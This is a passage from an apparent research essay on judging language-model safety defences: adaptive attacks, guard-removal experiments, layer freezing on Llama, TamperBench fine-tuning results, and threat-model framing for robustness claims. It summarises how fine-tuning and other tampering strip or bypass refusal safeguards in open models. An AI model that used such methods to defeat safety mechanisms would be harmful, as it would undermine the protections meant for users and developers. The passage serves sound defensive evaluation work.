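A successful new attack doesn't show whether refusals depended on a guard within the original range of requests. Suppose that an adaptive attack gets past each of two guards 95% of the time. On ordinary harmful requests, removing the first guard loses 60 refusals in 100, and removing the second loses 2. Refusals did depend on the first guard in that range, but there was never good evidence that they depended on the second. Telling these cases apart requires comparing refusals with and without the guard in the original range,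 with a matched control.

By that test, the layer freeze on Llama fits the second reading. After training on only five harmful examples, refusal rates were 91% to 96% with the freeze, at most 5% without it, and 16% to 24% when the researchers froze layers at the other end of the model instead. The defence collapsed at 100 examples, but that doesn't cancel the result at five. The middle-layer probe used with Vicuna is closer to the first reading, because it prevented few harmful answers even on plain requests.

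*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a particularly clear example of defences that work against only a limited range of attacks. The researchers tested 21 open models, including five with added defences, and all of them became highly harmful under at least one form of tampering while keeping most of their capability. In a separate experiment, they weakened a fine-tuning attack by shortening it and limiting harmful data to 2%. Booster, a defence they tuned for this setting, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The full-strength attack raised the score of every defended model in that experiment to 0.82 or higher.

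*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) presents attacks on thirteen defences. It says that some versions of the underlying techniques might improve robustness, but that the burden is on the defence to show this with a strong adaptive test.

An attack can also succeed by damaging the component. If fine-tuning destroys a safety adapter and refusals disappear with it, the attack has worked like a removal experiment and is evidence that the refusals depended on the adapter. If the model complies while the adapter is intact and active, the attack has bypassed it. Researchers therefore need to check whether the component was intact and active during a successful attack.

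### Stating the range of a claim

Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to disprove. They also say that an attack outside the stated threat model doesn't break the defence, though it may show that the defence is of limited use.

Safeguards for open models show why both parts of that rule matter. Tamirisa and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, claimed that even hundreds of steps of fine-tuning couldn't remove their safeguards. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested this defence and another with attacks that involve no fine-tuning. They report that attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, and that Tamirisa and colleagues' defence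 held up better than the other. These results don't refute the original claim, which concerned only fine-tuning. But someone who downloads an open model can use either kind of attack, so a developer who read the claim as a general promise of safety would have been badly misled.

The developer also has to fix the range before the test, because almost any defence works against some attack, and a developer who chose the range afterwards could pick one where it succeeds. The limit should be something the attacker can't easily change. "Up to 10 harmful examples" is a meaningful limit for a provider worried about customers including harmful data by accident, but almost worthless against a customer who controls the dataset.

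A claim about the layer freeze that states the conditions it covers might be that freezing layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B keeps refusals of AdvBench requests at 74% or more when 5 of 100 training examples are harmful, compared with at most 10% without the freeze. The claim would also say that the protection is nearly gone when 15 of the 100 are harmful. A provider can use this claim to decide whether the freeze suits its customers, and another researcher can try to disprove it.
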